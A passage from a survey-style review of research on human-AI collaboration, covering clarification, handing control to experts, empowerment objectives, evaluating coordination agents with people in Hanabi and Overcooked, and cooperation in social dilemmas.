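REVOIR also assumes that it will act as soon as its question is answered. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question of little immediate value can still be worth asking if its answer makes a better follow-up question possible. Its training method takes into account how much effort users are willing to spend.

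Calculations like these depend on good estimates of uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), language models had to place the piece a person described. The models asked more questions when their estimates were spread over several pieces, and nearly all the questions named the pieces the models might confuse. But the estimates were too weak a signal to predict the models' mistakes reliably.

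### Handing control to an expert

An agent may know the goal but lack the skill to reach it. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, call the resulting decision the yield-and-request-control problem. At every step, a coordination policy chooses whether the agent, called the novice, or an expert controls the novice's body. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, charges for the expert's time:

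$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R\,\mathbf 1[\text{expert acts}],$$

where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is a price between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 1 point per step and $\alpha=0.3$, handing over is worth about 0.7 per step. The novice should keep control where it can do better than that, setting aside effects on later steps.

The novice trains on tasks it can master alone, then faces unfamiliar ones with an expert it has never worked with. Danesh and colleagues therefore choose a coordination policy by simulating this situation beforehand, with the trained novice acting as the expert and a weaker version, trained on fewer tasks, acting as the novice.

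A comparison covered 23 methods for deciding when a novice should hand over to an expert, in 19 environments including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. Many of the methods hand over when the novice's confidence in its next action drops below a threshold. No method was best in more than three environments, and handing over at random, with a well-chosen probability, often beat more sophisticated rules. Policies trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did much better in about half the environments, so the methods could improve a lot. These policies usually did better when they saw the raw situation as well as the novice's internal signals, which suggests that a novice's confidence is a poor guide to when it needs help.

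The experts in the benchmark were programs, and using them carried a fixed penalty per step. A human expert's time may be more valuable at some moments than at others, and people vary more than these programs do.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to assistance games is that a wrong model of how people act can make an agent confident in the wrong goal. In the soup example, suppose the agent assumes that people walk toward the right ingredient 96% of the time, when the real figure is 70%. After one clue, it is 96% confident and expects 9.2 points from acting, so it doesn't ask. It actually averages 4 points, while asking would have earned 9. A second clue in the same direction raises its confidence to 99.8%, when it should be 84%.

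People can also be unsure of their own goals. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options paid best. An agent that modeled this learning correctly helped people who used most of the simulated learning strategies. People could end up worse off than with no help if the agent assumed they already knew what they wanted and made only random errors. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a later review by one of the paper's authors, describes this as a specific failure of the assumption that people act rationally.

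The agent's own behaviour can also make its model of the person out of date. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) studied people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm. When the robot showed them what it had inferred, they changed how they used the joystick. A robot that accounted for this change could identify their goals more accurately.

One approach is to assume that people make some mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how reliable a simulated robot assumed a person to be, and a middle value worked best. A robot that models people's actions as random can't learn from them, and one that models people as perfect can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same best action. Another approach is to fit the model to recordings of people's behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. Their assistants trained with purely reward-maximising models of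 people did worst when paired with other models of people.

Agents can also consider several models of the person and give more weight to those that predict well. This works only if at least one of the models is roughly right. If all of them are wrong, making the agent easy to correct limits the damage, but this doesn't help if the agent's first mistake is irreversible.

### Increasing a person's options

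Some researchers train the agent to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions can affect the future, instead of inferring the goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) supports this approach by arguing that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to harmful help. It also extends the measure beyond the single time step used in some earlier work.

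The usual definition of empowerment is

$$\max_{p(a^n\mid s_t)} I(a^n;s_{t+n}\mid s_t),$$

where $a^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $s_{t+n}$ is the state that follows. The mutual information $I$ measures how strongly the two are linked. If a person can choose freely among four rooms, their empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. Unlocking four more rooms raises it to 3 bits, whichever room the person wants.

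Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used the idea to train a coding assistant called Empower. Programmers often have to fix long suggestions that start well and then go wrong. Empower learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Its training data consist of programs that people wrote. From a random point $n$ in a program, the method takes the longest continuation that a language model $\hat\pi$ finds sufficiently likely:

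$$i^*=\max\{i:-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\},$$

where $\ell$ is the program text and $\eta$ is a threshold. If $\eta=1$, the continuation must have a probability above one half. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.77 and all four have 0.23, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

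In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred Empower to a strong baseline ($p=0.015$). They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. When a language model simulated the programmer, Empower's success rate on difficult coding problems was more than double that of the strongest baseline.

These results support stopping at points of uncertainty, but they are weaker evidence for empowerment in general. The method uses predictable text as a stand-in for low empowerment, a link that holds only approximately and under certain assumptions. Predicting what a programmer will write next also involves an implicit guess about the programmer's goal.

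Empowerment does not always capture what makes an action useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) discusses an example from earlier research in which the keys of an assistive interface are randomly swapped. Each key still has a distinct effect, so the one-step information between commands and results is unchanged, but the person can no longer find the right key. The earlier researchers proposed adding a term to the objective, assuming that people give noisier commands through a confusing interface.

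*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) addresses the problem that increasing one person's power can reduce another's. If two people want to use the same room, an agent that gives one of them the only key increases that person's options and may shut the other out. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that fairly combines the power of everyone affected. The agent doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal, but it does need a model of how people would act under each possible goal. If that model is wrong, the agent could still misjudge how much power people have.

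## Measuring how well an agent works with people

Testing an agent with people is slow and expensive, so designers usually test it with artificial partners first. Each kind of partner tests something different, so a good score with one kind doesn't guarantee a good score with another.

| Test partner | What a good score shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent (self-play) | The agent can do the task with a partner that has all its habits | Nobody else may be able to work with it |
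| An agent from another run of the same method (cross-play) | The agent doesn't rely on accidents of its own training run | All the runs may share habits that confuse people |
| Agents made by other methods | The agent copes with some habits that its own method didn't produce | None of these partners may play like a person |
| A human proxy | The agent can work with the human habits the proxy learned | The proxy may lack rare habits or fail to adapt as people do |
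| Real people | These people did well with the agent in this task | Other people, tasks or working conditions may give a different result |

This order suits partners who do the same job. It makes less sense for an assistant like AssistanceZero, which must infer a goal only the person knows, because two copies of it would have no person to learn it from.

Results have often differed between stages of evaluation. Bard and colleagues found in 2019 that learned Hanabi agents from different training runs scored barely above zero when they played together. Later methods nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but high-entropy agents still did no better than plain self-play agents when paired with bots trained on human games.

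Success with people in one game doesn't always carry over to another, either. Fictitious co-play did well with people in Overcooked, but in Hanabi it averaged only 14.0 points with the two-player bots of Dizdarević and colleagues, even though it had trained with 144 partners. An off-belief learning agent averaged 21.0 with the same bots. Other-play averaged 13.9 but had a median of 19, so many of its games went fairly well while others failed badly.

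Different stages of evaluation sometimes give the same result. For example, the cross-environment co-play agent of Zhang and colleagues ranked first in cross-play, with a human proxy, and with 73 people.

### How well proxies predict people

In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked experiments, the agent trained on human data had a larger lead when tested with a proxy for human players than with real people, perhaps because the proxy, unlike people, couldn't learn during a game.

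A proxy can also resemble people overall but lack some of their conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human Hanabi games and compared how often its plays failed with the rate predicted from the literal content of the hints. When a partner had just given a colour hint about the clone's newest card, its plays failed 60 percentage points less often than predicted, so it had clearly learned this common convention.

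The clone had not learned the rarer ones. After a colour hint about a different card, people also beat the prediction by a wide margin, but the clone did not clearly beat it. When the clone played its newest card without any hint about it, the play failed 95.5% of the time. People make such plays too, but they choose the right moments, and their plays fail 49 percentage points less often than predicted. Each kind of unhinted play makes up only about 1% of the plays in the human games, so the clone had few examples to learn from, and its overall accuracy at predicting human moves would hardly reveal the problem.

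This clone was much weaker than the bots in Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge. It scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so Fukushima and Puphal had to test it with an off-belief learning agent. The challenge bots learned from far more games and then trained further with reinforcement learning, but nobody has yet run this test on them. In Fukushima and Puphal's study, clones of an artificial agent kept more of its conventions as the number of training games grew, so the challenge bots may have kept more human conventions than this clone did.

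### Designing a study with people

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, with an agent trained by other-play as partners for human players. After a short practice game, 29 people each played three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants.

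Balancing the order matters because people improve with practice. Scores in this study were significantly higher in the second set of games. If everyone had played with SmartBot first, the other-play agent would have looked better than it was. Balancing cancels the average effect of practice, though a habit learned with one partner may still help or hurt with the next. Researchers can avoid this carryover by giving each person only one partner, but then they need more participants.

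The right number of games depends on the question. One game per partner tests how well an agent works with a new partner, while a long series also tests whether the pair improves. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 rounds of Overcooked in the Cramped Room layout, either with a self-play agent or with another person. Excluding inactive participants left 23 human-agent pairs and 18 human pairs. The human pairs improved steadily, but the human-agent pairs' scores stayed level.

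McDonald and Gonzalez think those people were probably learning too, but that it didn't show because the agent could do most of the task alone. They also counted who delivered each dish and found that people made a larger share of the deliveries as the rounds went on, with no significant change in the total.

Human pairs are a useful comparison only if they play under the same conditions as human-agent pairs. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), each of 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. Because the same people played with every type of partner, differences in skill between groups can't explain the results. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited their two groups separately, so such differences could affect their comparison. Records of online games are a poor substitute because, as Bard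 and colleagues noticed, Hanabi players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

### When scores and ratings disagree

Siu and colleagues' 2021 study found no significant difference in score between SmartBot and the other-play agent (p = 0.709). In direct comparisons, however, participants favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they trusted more, understood better and would rather play with. They were split on the eighth, which asked about mental workload. Some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

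The difference was larger among experienced participants. The 19 who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent lower than the 10 novices did on questions about teamwork and understanding, while the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed.

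The study doesn't show that the two agents were equally good at scoring. Hanabi scores vary widely, because a team that loses all its lives gets nothing. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 87 independent games per agent, the margin of error on the difference between the averages would be about

$$1.96\times 8\times\sqrt{2/87}\approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

A real difference of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. The evidence about preferences is much stronger, because people favoured the same agent on almost every question.

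A later study shows that people don't always prefer agents that follow hand-written rules. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight Hanabi agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two randomly chosen agents, and the analysis excluded the first game with each agent as practice. Off-belief learning agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, while the other-play agent again did poorly.

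The researchers also checked which scores predicted these ratings. The table leaves out an agent that moved at random, because including it makes the scores with people, copies and unrelated agents look like much better predictors.

| Agent's average score | Correlation with people's teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| With people | 0.20 |
| With a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| With other runs of the same method (learned agents only) | 0.23 |
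| With a pool of unrelated agents | 0.05, not significant |

A correlation of 0.20 means the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The exact ranking of these measures is uncertain because the study included only eight agents, each with a single average self-play or cross-play score.

Other-play had the highest average with the pool of unrelated agents, 16.4 points, yet people rated it poorly. The off-belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8 with the same pool and were among people's favourites. With Dizdarević and colleagues' bots, off-belief learning scored 7 points higher than other-play, which matches the order in which people ranked them. This is only one comparison, and the versions of the agents may differ, but it suggests that a few human-like test partners can be more informative than a large mix of artificial ones.

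People seem to judge a partner partly by its obvious mistakes. Participants in the 2025 study could press a button when a move looked questionable. In 43% of the presses that came after the agent played a card, the agent should have known the card was unplayable. Such plays were rare in games between agents, so they barely affected average scores there.

### Counting what partners do for each other

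Ratings measure how people felt about a partner, but not how the team did its work. Biswas and colleagues therefore counted constructive handoffs, in which one player passes another an item that ends up in a finished soup.

Suppose two teams in Counter Circuit each deliver two soups and score 40 points. In one team, each cook fetches three onions, fills a pot and serves the soup, so the team has no handoffs. In the other, Ana puts six onions on the counter, and Ben picks them up, fills both pots and serves. That team has six constructive handoffs. If Ben had put an onion back and Ana had passed it to him again, that exchange would have counted as non-constructive.

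A third team might also score 40 points with one cook doing everything while the other stands still. It has no handoffs, just like the team whose cooks worked separately, so telling the two teams apart requires counting each player's own work as well as the handoffs.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of whom took part only in a pilot. They tested four agents trained with partner populations: fictitious co-play, MEP, COLE and HSP. The table gives average results with people. An "offer" is an action that could start a handoff, such as putting an onion on the counter.

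| Agent | Counter Circuit: score / constructive handoffs | Forced Coordination: score / constructive handoffs | Offers the agent ignored: Counter Circuit / Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 / 1.9 | 57 / 11.4 | 70% / 38% |
| MEP | 50 / 0.9 | 44 / 8.7 | 82% / 40% |
| HSP | 41 / 1.4 | 61 / 12.1 | 81% / 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 23 / 1.0 | 35 / 7.1 | 98% / 37% |

Scores and constructive handoffs had a correlation of 0.81 in Forced Coordination and only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The correlation is high in Forced Coordination largely because the layout requires handoffs. One cook can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving area. Every soup therefore takes four handoffs, three for the onions and one for the dish, so a reader can infer almost everything about cooperation there from the score. At 20 points per soup, a score of 57 should come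 with about 11.4 handoffs, which is what the table shows.

Counter Circuit is different because each cook can make soup alone. Teams with COLE delivered almost four soups on average, which takes about 15 onions and dishes, but they completed fewer than two constructive handoffs. Biswas and colleagues argue that agents rarely discover handoffs during training in such kitchens. A handoff earns nothing unless the partner does its part, so agents learn to work separately.

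The researchers also tried a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to use. COLE scored 36 points with 0.6 constructive handoffs, while following the partner's plan would have produced about 4.4 handoffs. HSP and fictitious co-play used none of the onions they were offered and scored zero. This is a stronger test than counting people's offers, because a person may put an onion down just to free their hands.

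### Whether working separately is a fault

Cooks who work separately don't have to wait for each other, and neither can ruin the other's plan. If working separately is as fast as any alternative, a low handoff count is no reason to criticise the agent. In Counter Circuit, however, passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it, if the partner picks them up.

Suppose that working separately earns 80 points. Passing earns 100 if the partner cooperates and 40 if the onions just sit there. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, passing is better when

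$$100q+40(1-q)>80,$$

which means $q$ is above two thirds. The agents in the study took up at most 30% of people's offers in Counter Circuit, so a sensible person would soon stop making them. The agent would then have no reason to watch for offers. Each would be doing the best thing given what the other does, and the team would still earn 20 points less than it could. In this case low interdependence is a fault, and the designer can fix the agent's half of it.

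In preliminary runs, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive handoffs to the training reward. Handoffs increased, but scores stayed about the same, so rewarding handoffs directly may produce an agent that passes onions without making the team more productive. It seems better to use the handoff count to diagnose problems, mainly by checking whether the agent responds when a person offers a faster way to work.

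### The same agent at two speeds

Simulated partners usually act at the same time steps as the agent, so tests with them can't reveal timing problems. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) tested one self-play policy at two speeds with people, who each played 20 rounds of Overcooked. In one study, the agent acted in every frame. In the other, it waited between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of human pairs.

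After exclusions, 91 people played with the fast agent and 85 with the slowed one. The researchers compared both groups with the same 62 human pairs. At machine speed, the human-agent teams delivered 13% as many soups as human pairs or agent pairs, whichever did better. At human speed, they delivered 75% as many, still significantly fewer than human pairs (p = 0.04) and agent pairs (p = 0.03).

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 overstates the improvement. Slowing the agent also slowed the pairs of agents, which had been by far the fastest teams, so the ratio would have risen even if the mixed teams had delivered no more soup than before. How the teams divided the work is better evidence that timing matters. People working with the fast agent did more of every part of the job than the agent did. With the slowed agent, the partners specialised. The agent contributed most to filling the pots, and people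 did more of the plating and delivery.

The exclusions also make the comparison with human pairs less certain. Roessling and colleagues dropped 45% of the people they recruited for human pairs, but 10% of those who played with the fast agent and 22% of those who played with the slowed one. The remaining human pairs may have been unusually committed. The agent had also trained only with partners as fast as itself, so an agent trained with slower partners might do better at full speed.

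### A checklist for claims that an agent "coordinates with humans"

- Who were the partners? "Human-like" often means a proxy, and even a good proxy may lack rare conventions.
- If people took part, how many were there, how experienced were they, and how many did the researchers exclude from each group?
- Had the agent trained in the same setting, or with data from the same community of players?
- Did the researchers randomise or balance the order of partners and allow for practice?
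- Did people play once with each partner or long enough to adapt?
- How did human pairs do under the same conditions?
- Does "no difference" come with a margin of error, and does a good average hide many complete failures?
- Did people want to work with the agent again, and did experts and beginners agree?
- Could one player have done the whole task? If so, who did the work, and did the agent respond to offers of help?
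- How fast did the agent act, and would it act at that speed in real use?

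## Cooperating when interests differ

In a mixed-motive setting, a plan that is good for the team can be bad for one of its members. Besides coordinating, an agent has to decide whether cooperation is in its interest, which partners to cooperate with, and how to keep cooperation going when a member could gain by stopping.

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies the choice of partner in a fruit-gathering game. Some fruit takes two agents to collect, and each agent scores only for the kinds it wants. An agent that wants apples can fail by waiting at a large apple for a partner who wants only plums, or by settling for small fruit when its partner would have helped with a large one. The researchers' agent used imitation to learn how to pursue each goal and reinforcement learning to learn which goal to choose. It outscored earlier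 methods for ad hoc teamwork.

These agents never gain by acting against a partner's interests. In a social dilemma, by contrast, each player earns more by acting selfishly, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all act selfishly.

### Two dilemmas and a coordination game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used these payoffs, with the player's own points first:

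| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Player defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

Defecting earns 37 instead of 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is therefore the better choice in a single game, but two players who both defect get 17 each instead of the 30 each they would have got by cooperating.

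The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In the version that Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, ran, four players each have 20 tokens. If player $i$ contributes $g_i$ to a common account, the payoff is

$$\pi_i = 20-g_i+0.4\sum_{n=1}^{4} g_n.$$

For each token contributed, a player gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Each player ends with 32 if everyone contributes everything, and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. If one player free-rides while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 44 and the contributors with 24 each.

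The same study included a weakest-link game, where the lowest contribution determines what everybody gets:

$$\pi_i = 20-g_i+1.6\min_n g_n.$$

Nobody gains here by putting in less effort than the others, so no one is tempted to free-ride, but the players have to trust each other. A player who puts in 20 hours ends with 32 if all the others do the same, and with nothing if one of them puts in zero.

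### When a threat of retaliation is enough

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma gives players a way to punish defection. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability $\delta$, and that both players use a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for the rest of the game. A player who keeps cooperating expects $30/(1-\delta)$ points in total. One who defects now gets 37 once and 17 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

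$$\frac{30}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;37+\frac{17\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta\ge 7/20=0.35$. At $\delta=0.8$ a game lasts five rounds on average, and cooperating is worth 150 points against 105 for defecting. At $\delta=0.2$ the figures are 37.5 and 41.25, so the threat is too weak.

Even a strong threat doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect too. At $\delta=0.8$, suppose the partner uses grim trigger with probability $q$ and otherwise always defects. Grim trigger earns $150q+68(1-q)$ and constant defection earns $105q+85(1-q)$, so grim trigger is better if $q$ is above about 27%. Players therefore need some reason to expect cooperation, and conversation can give them one.

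### An algorithm that could make promises

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built one of the first programs to use conversation in this way. They began by comparing 25 algorithms in many two-player repeated games. The best, S++, chooses among ready-made strategies called experts, some of which offer the partner a deal and punish any breach of it. S++ also keeps an aspiration level $\alpha$, the payoff per round it thinks it can achieve, and considers only experts that could reach it. After following an expert for $m$ rounds with an average payoff of $R$, it sets

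$$\alpha\leftarrow\lambda^m\alpha+(1-\lambda^m)R,$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. In the game above, S++ with an aspiration of 25 would ignore an expert that could earn at most 17. If its actual earnings stayed near 17, its aspiration would sink until that expert became acceptable.

S++ cooperated well with its own copies, but when it played four games with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other either. The researchers then added cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit the sender to anything. The new version, S#, announces the aim of its current expert strategy and favours experts that fit its partner's latest proposal. Both sides pick their messages from a fixed list.

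In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#, without being told who their partner was. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#, and the two kinds of pair did about equally well. S# sent more threats and expressions of hate, while people sent more praise, but participants rated messages from both as about equally useful.

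Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, and more than a person paired with S#. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to loyalty and honesty. S# rarely abandoned cooperation that was working, and it usually did what it had proposed. Many people stopped cooperating while it was working, which almost always lowered their scores, and a sizable share broke promises.

### Bots inside human groups

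A machine can also help people cooperate with each other. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) placed people in networks of 20 and asked each to choose a colour different from their neighbours'. Everyone's bonus depended on how quickly the whole network succeeded, so this was a coordination problem, not a social dilemma. It was still hard because a choice that suits one neighbourhood can block a solution for the whole network.

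Shirado and Christakis ran an experiment with 4,000 people in 230 networks, many of which also had three bots. The bots normally took the best colour for their own position, but in some networks they chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. When the bots were centrally placed and chose at random 10% of the time, 85% of networks finished within the five-minute limit, compared with 67% of all-human networks, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. Bots with no randomness or 30% randomness didn't help. The slightly random bots also changed how people played with one another, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' own neighbours.

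Shirado and Christakis later studied a social dilemma in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), in which 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end.

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, let an agent learn its own strategy for changing the links between players by practising with simulated people. The agent, called a social planner, then joined groups of 16 people who played 15 rounds for money. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. In every round, the planner saw the whole network and everyone's last choice and recommended links to make or break. Players could refuse its recommendations.

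| Who changed the links | People | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 176 | 42.8% |
| A program making random recommendations | 208 | 57.0% |
| A rule that separates cooperators from defectors | 176 | 61.2% |
| The learned planner | 208 | 77.7% |

Groups started at 69.5% on average, so only the learned planner raised cooperation above its starting level. Earlier strategies had cut defectors off, but the planner often connected them to cooperators, especially early in the game. It also broke links between defectors, so a typical defector had a few neighbours who nearly all cooperated. McKee and colleagues think that cooperation is contagious and that the planner encouraged defectors to follow their neighbours' example. The planner did not work by making defection unprofitable, because defectors never earned less on average than cooperators. A small neighbourhood also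 limits the damage a defector does, because a defector takes 0.20 per round from two cooperating neighbours but 0.80 from eight.

### Language models in repeated games

S# could only send messages from a fixed list, but a language model can discuss a deal freely. Anwar and Georgalos paired people with GPT-5.2, now an older model, in seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with $\delta=0.8$. The 234 participants knew whether their partner was an AI or a person.

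| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83.2% |
| Another person | Before every round | 69.0% |

The threat of retaliation was strong enough to sustain cooperation in all four conditions, but without chat many people didn't try cooperating. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating. People without chat did so in only 50–65% of games, but a single conversation was enough to raise that rate.

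People also played differently with the two kinds of partner. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move), which an estimated 40% of participants used. With the AI, an estimated 40% always cooperated and 0% played tit-for-tat. These estimates are rough because tit-for-tat and constant cooperation look identical until someone defects.

The table overstates how much the AI gets people to cooperate, because it also includes the AI's own steady cooperation. Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a person, but this difference was no longer statistically significant by the last three games.

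People can cooperate less with a reliably kind machine than with another person when they never meet the same partner twice. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner and after an exchange of messages. The researchers gave language models a cooperative, selfish or "fair" character. People cooperated with fair agents, which weighed the common good but slightly favoured themselves, about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with purely cooperative agents, and even less with selfish ones.

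In such a game, players face no penalty for exploiting a partner who always cooperates. GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat with partners it would meet again, so it usually retaliated when exploited. But an unconditional cooperator doesn't always fare badly. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* found that the odds of cooperating were more than twice as high for people playing repeatedly with a partner who always cooperated as for people whose partner chose at random. A tit-for-tat partner had a similar effect.

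Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. This does not show that broken promises help, because the fair agents differed from the others in what they wrote and how they reasoned, and people's cooperation was most closely related to how much they thought other participants were cooperating.

Language models may also play in a person's place, so it matters how they respond to incentives. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares learning algorithms with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Anwar and Georgalos, two GPT-3.5 agents that played each other in an earlier version of that paper cooperated often but hardly reacted to the chance of another round. Such an agent would keep cooperating even when that chance was below the 0.35 threshold, where a self-interested partner would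 take advantage of it. Akata and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4 tended to keep defecting after its partner defected once. GPT-5.2 also punished for longer than people did. With these payoffs, if a pair never returns to cooperation after one mistake, each player loses 13 points in every later round.

### Suspecting that others use AI

AI can affect cooperation even when no machine takes part. Atella-Suri and Kube recruited 241 people for the public goods and weakest-link games. Their main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. About half knew that nobody in their group was allowed to use it, and the rest knew that some members might be using it.

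| Average choice, out of 20 | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, public goods game | 9.53 | 7.39 | 22% |
| Effort, weakest-link game | 12.62 | 10.40 | 18% |

The researchers had expected the lower contributions in the public goods game, though the evidence for them is fairly weak (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). In the weakest-link game, they had predicted more effort because they thought AI would help people see that high effort was best for everyone. Participants instead expected less effort from the others, and they also felt less close to group members who might use AI.

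The participants had some reason to be cautious. The researchers asked two chatbots for advice 100 times each. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero effort 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended the maximum 95 times. If one group member follows ChatGPT's usual advice and another follows Gemini's, the one who makes the maximum effort ends with nothing. In the public goods game, ChatGPT recommended contributing nothing 95 times and Gemini 43 times.

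### Whether people cooperate less with machines

Researchers use the term "machine penalty" for people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that studies have repeatedly found this penalty, but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

Part of the disagreement comes from the type of behaviour studied. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. People were 0.65 standard deviations less generous to machines than to other people, for example when dividing money with a partner who had no say. In economic games where each side has to anticipate the other, the difference in how people treated machines and humans was only 0.09 standard deviations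 and not statistically significant.

Giving less to a machine may be sensible. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, most of people's concern for a machine partner's payoff disappeared when the earnings went to nobody or to the machine. Some studies may therefore have measured reluctance to waste money rather than dislike of machines.

The penalty also depends on what people can see. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and a bot in a ten-round public goods game and labeled the bot either a human or an AI. Among 236 participants, the label changed average contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't reward or punish the bot specifically. Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty when partners could talk, but they had no human pairs without chat, so their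 experiment can't show whether talking removed a penalty.

### The disclosure dilemma

Telling people that their partner is a machine may leave both sides worse off if it makes people cooperate less. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* by giving people true or false information about their partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bots were better than people at inducing cooperation, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. Participants' bias against bots persisted as the game went on, even though the bots cooperated. The researchers say in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-machine interactions* (2019) that society will have to decide where transparency matters more than efficiency. Meta faced the same choice with CICERO, whose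 opponents didn't know that a particular game included an AI.

Newer results weaken the case for concealing that a partner is a machine. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment without revealing what the partners were, and the main results stayed the same, so the fair agents' success did not depend on concealment. Disclosure still had a drawback, since people who knew their partner was a machine broke more promises than people playing with each other.

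Concealment may also do harm that does not show up in experiments with a single hidden bot. If machines often pass as people, everyone has reason to doubt that a partner is human, and Atella-Suri and Kube's participants contributed less merely because others might be using AI. But they cite a conflicting 2025 study by Dvorak and colleagues, in which cooperation fell when people knew that AI was making their partner's decisions but not when they were unsure. A designer who wants both honesty and cooperation could let the machine talk and tell people whom it represents, since people care more about a machine's earnings when a person receives them.

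## Checking whether a person and an AI do better together than apart

A person and an AI can cooperate smoothly and still do worse than one of them would have done alone. To check for this, researchers need to measure how the person alone, the AI alone, and the pair perform on the same task. If the pair does better than the person alone, the AI has helped that person. Complementarity is a stricter standard that requires the pair to do better than either would alone.

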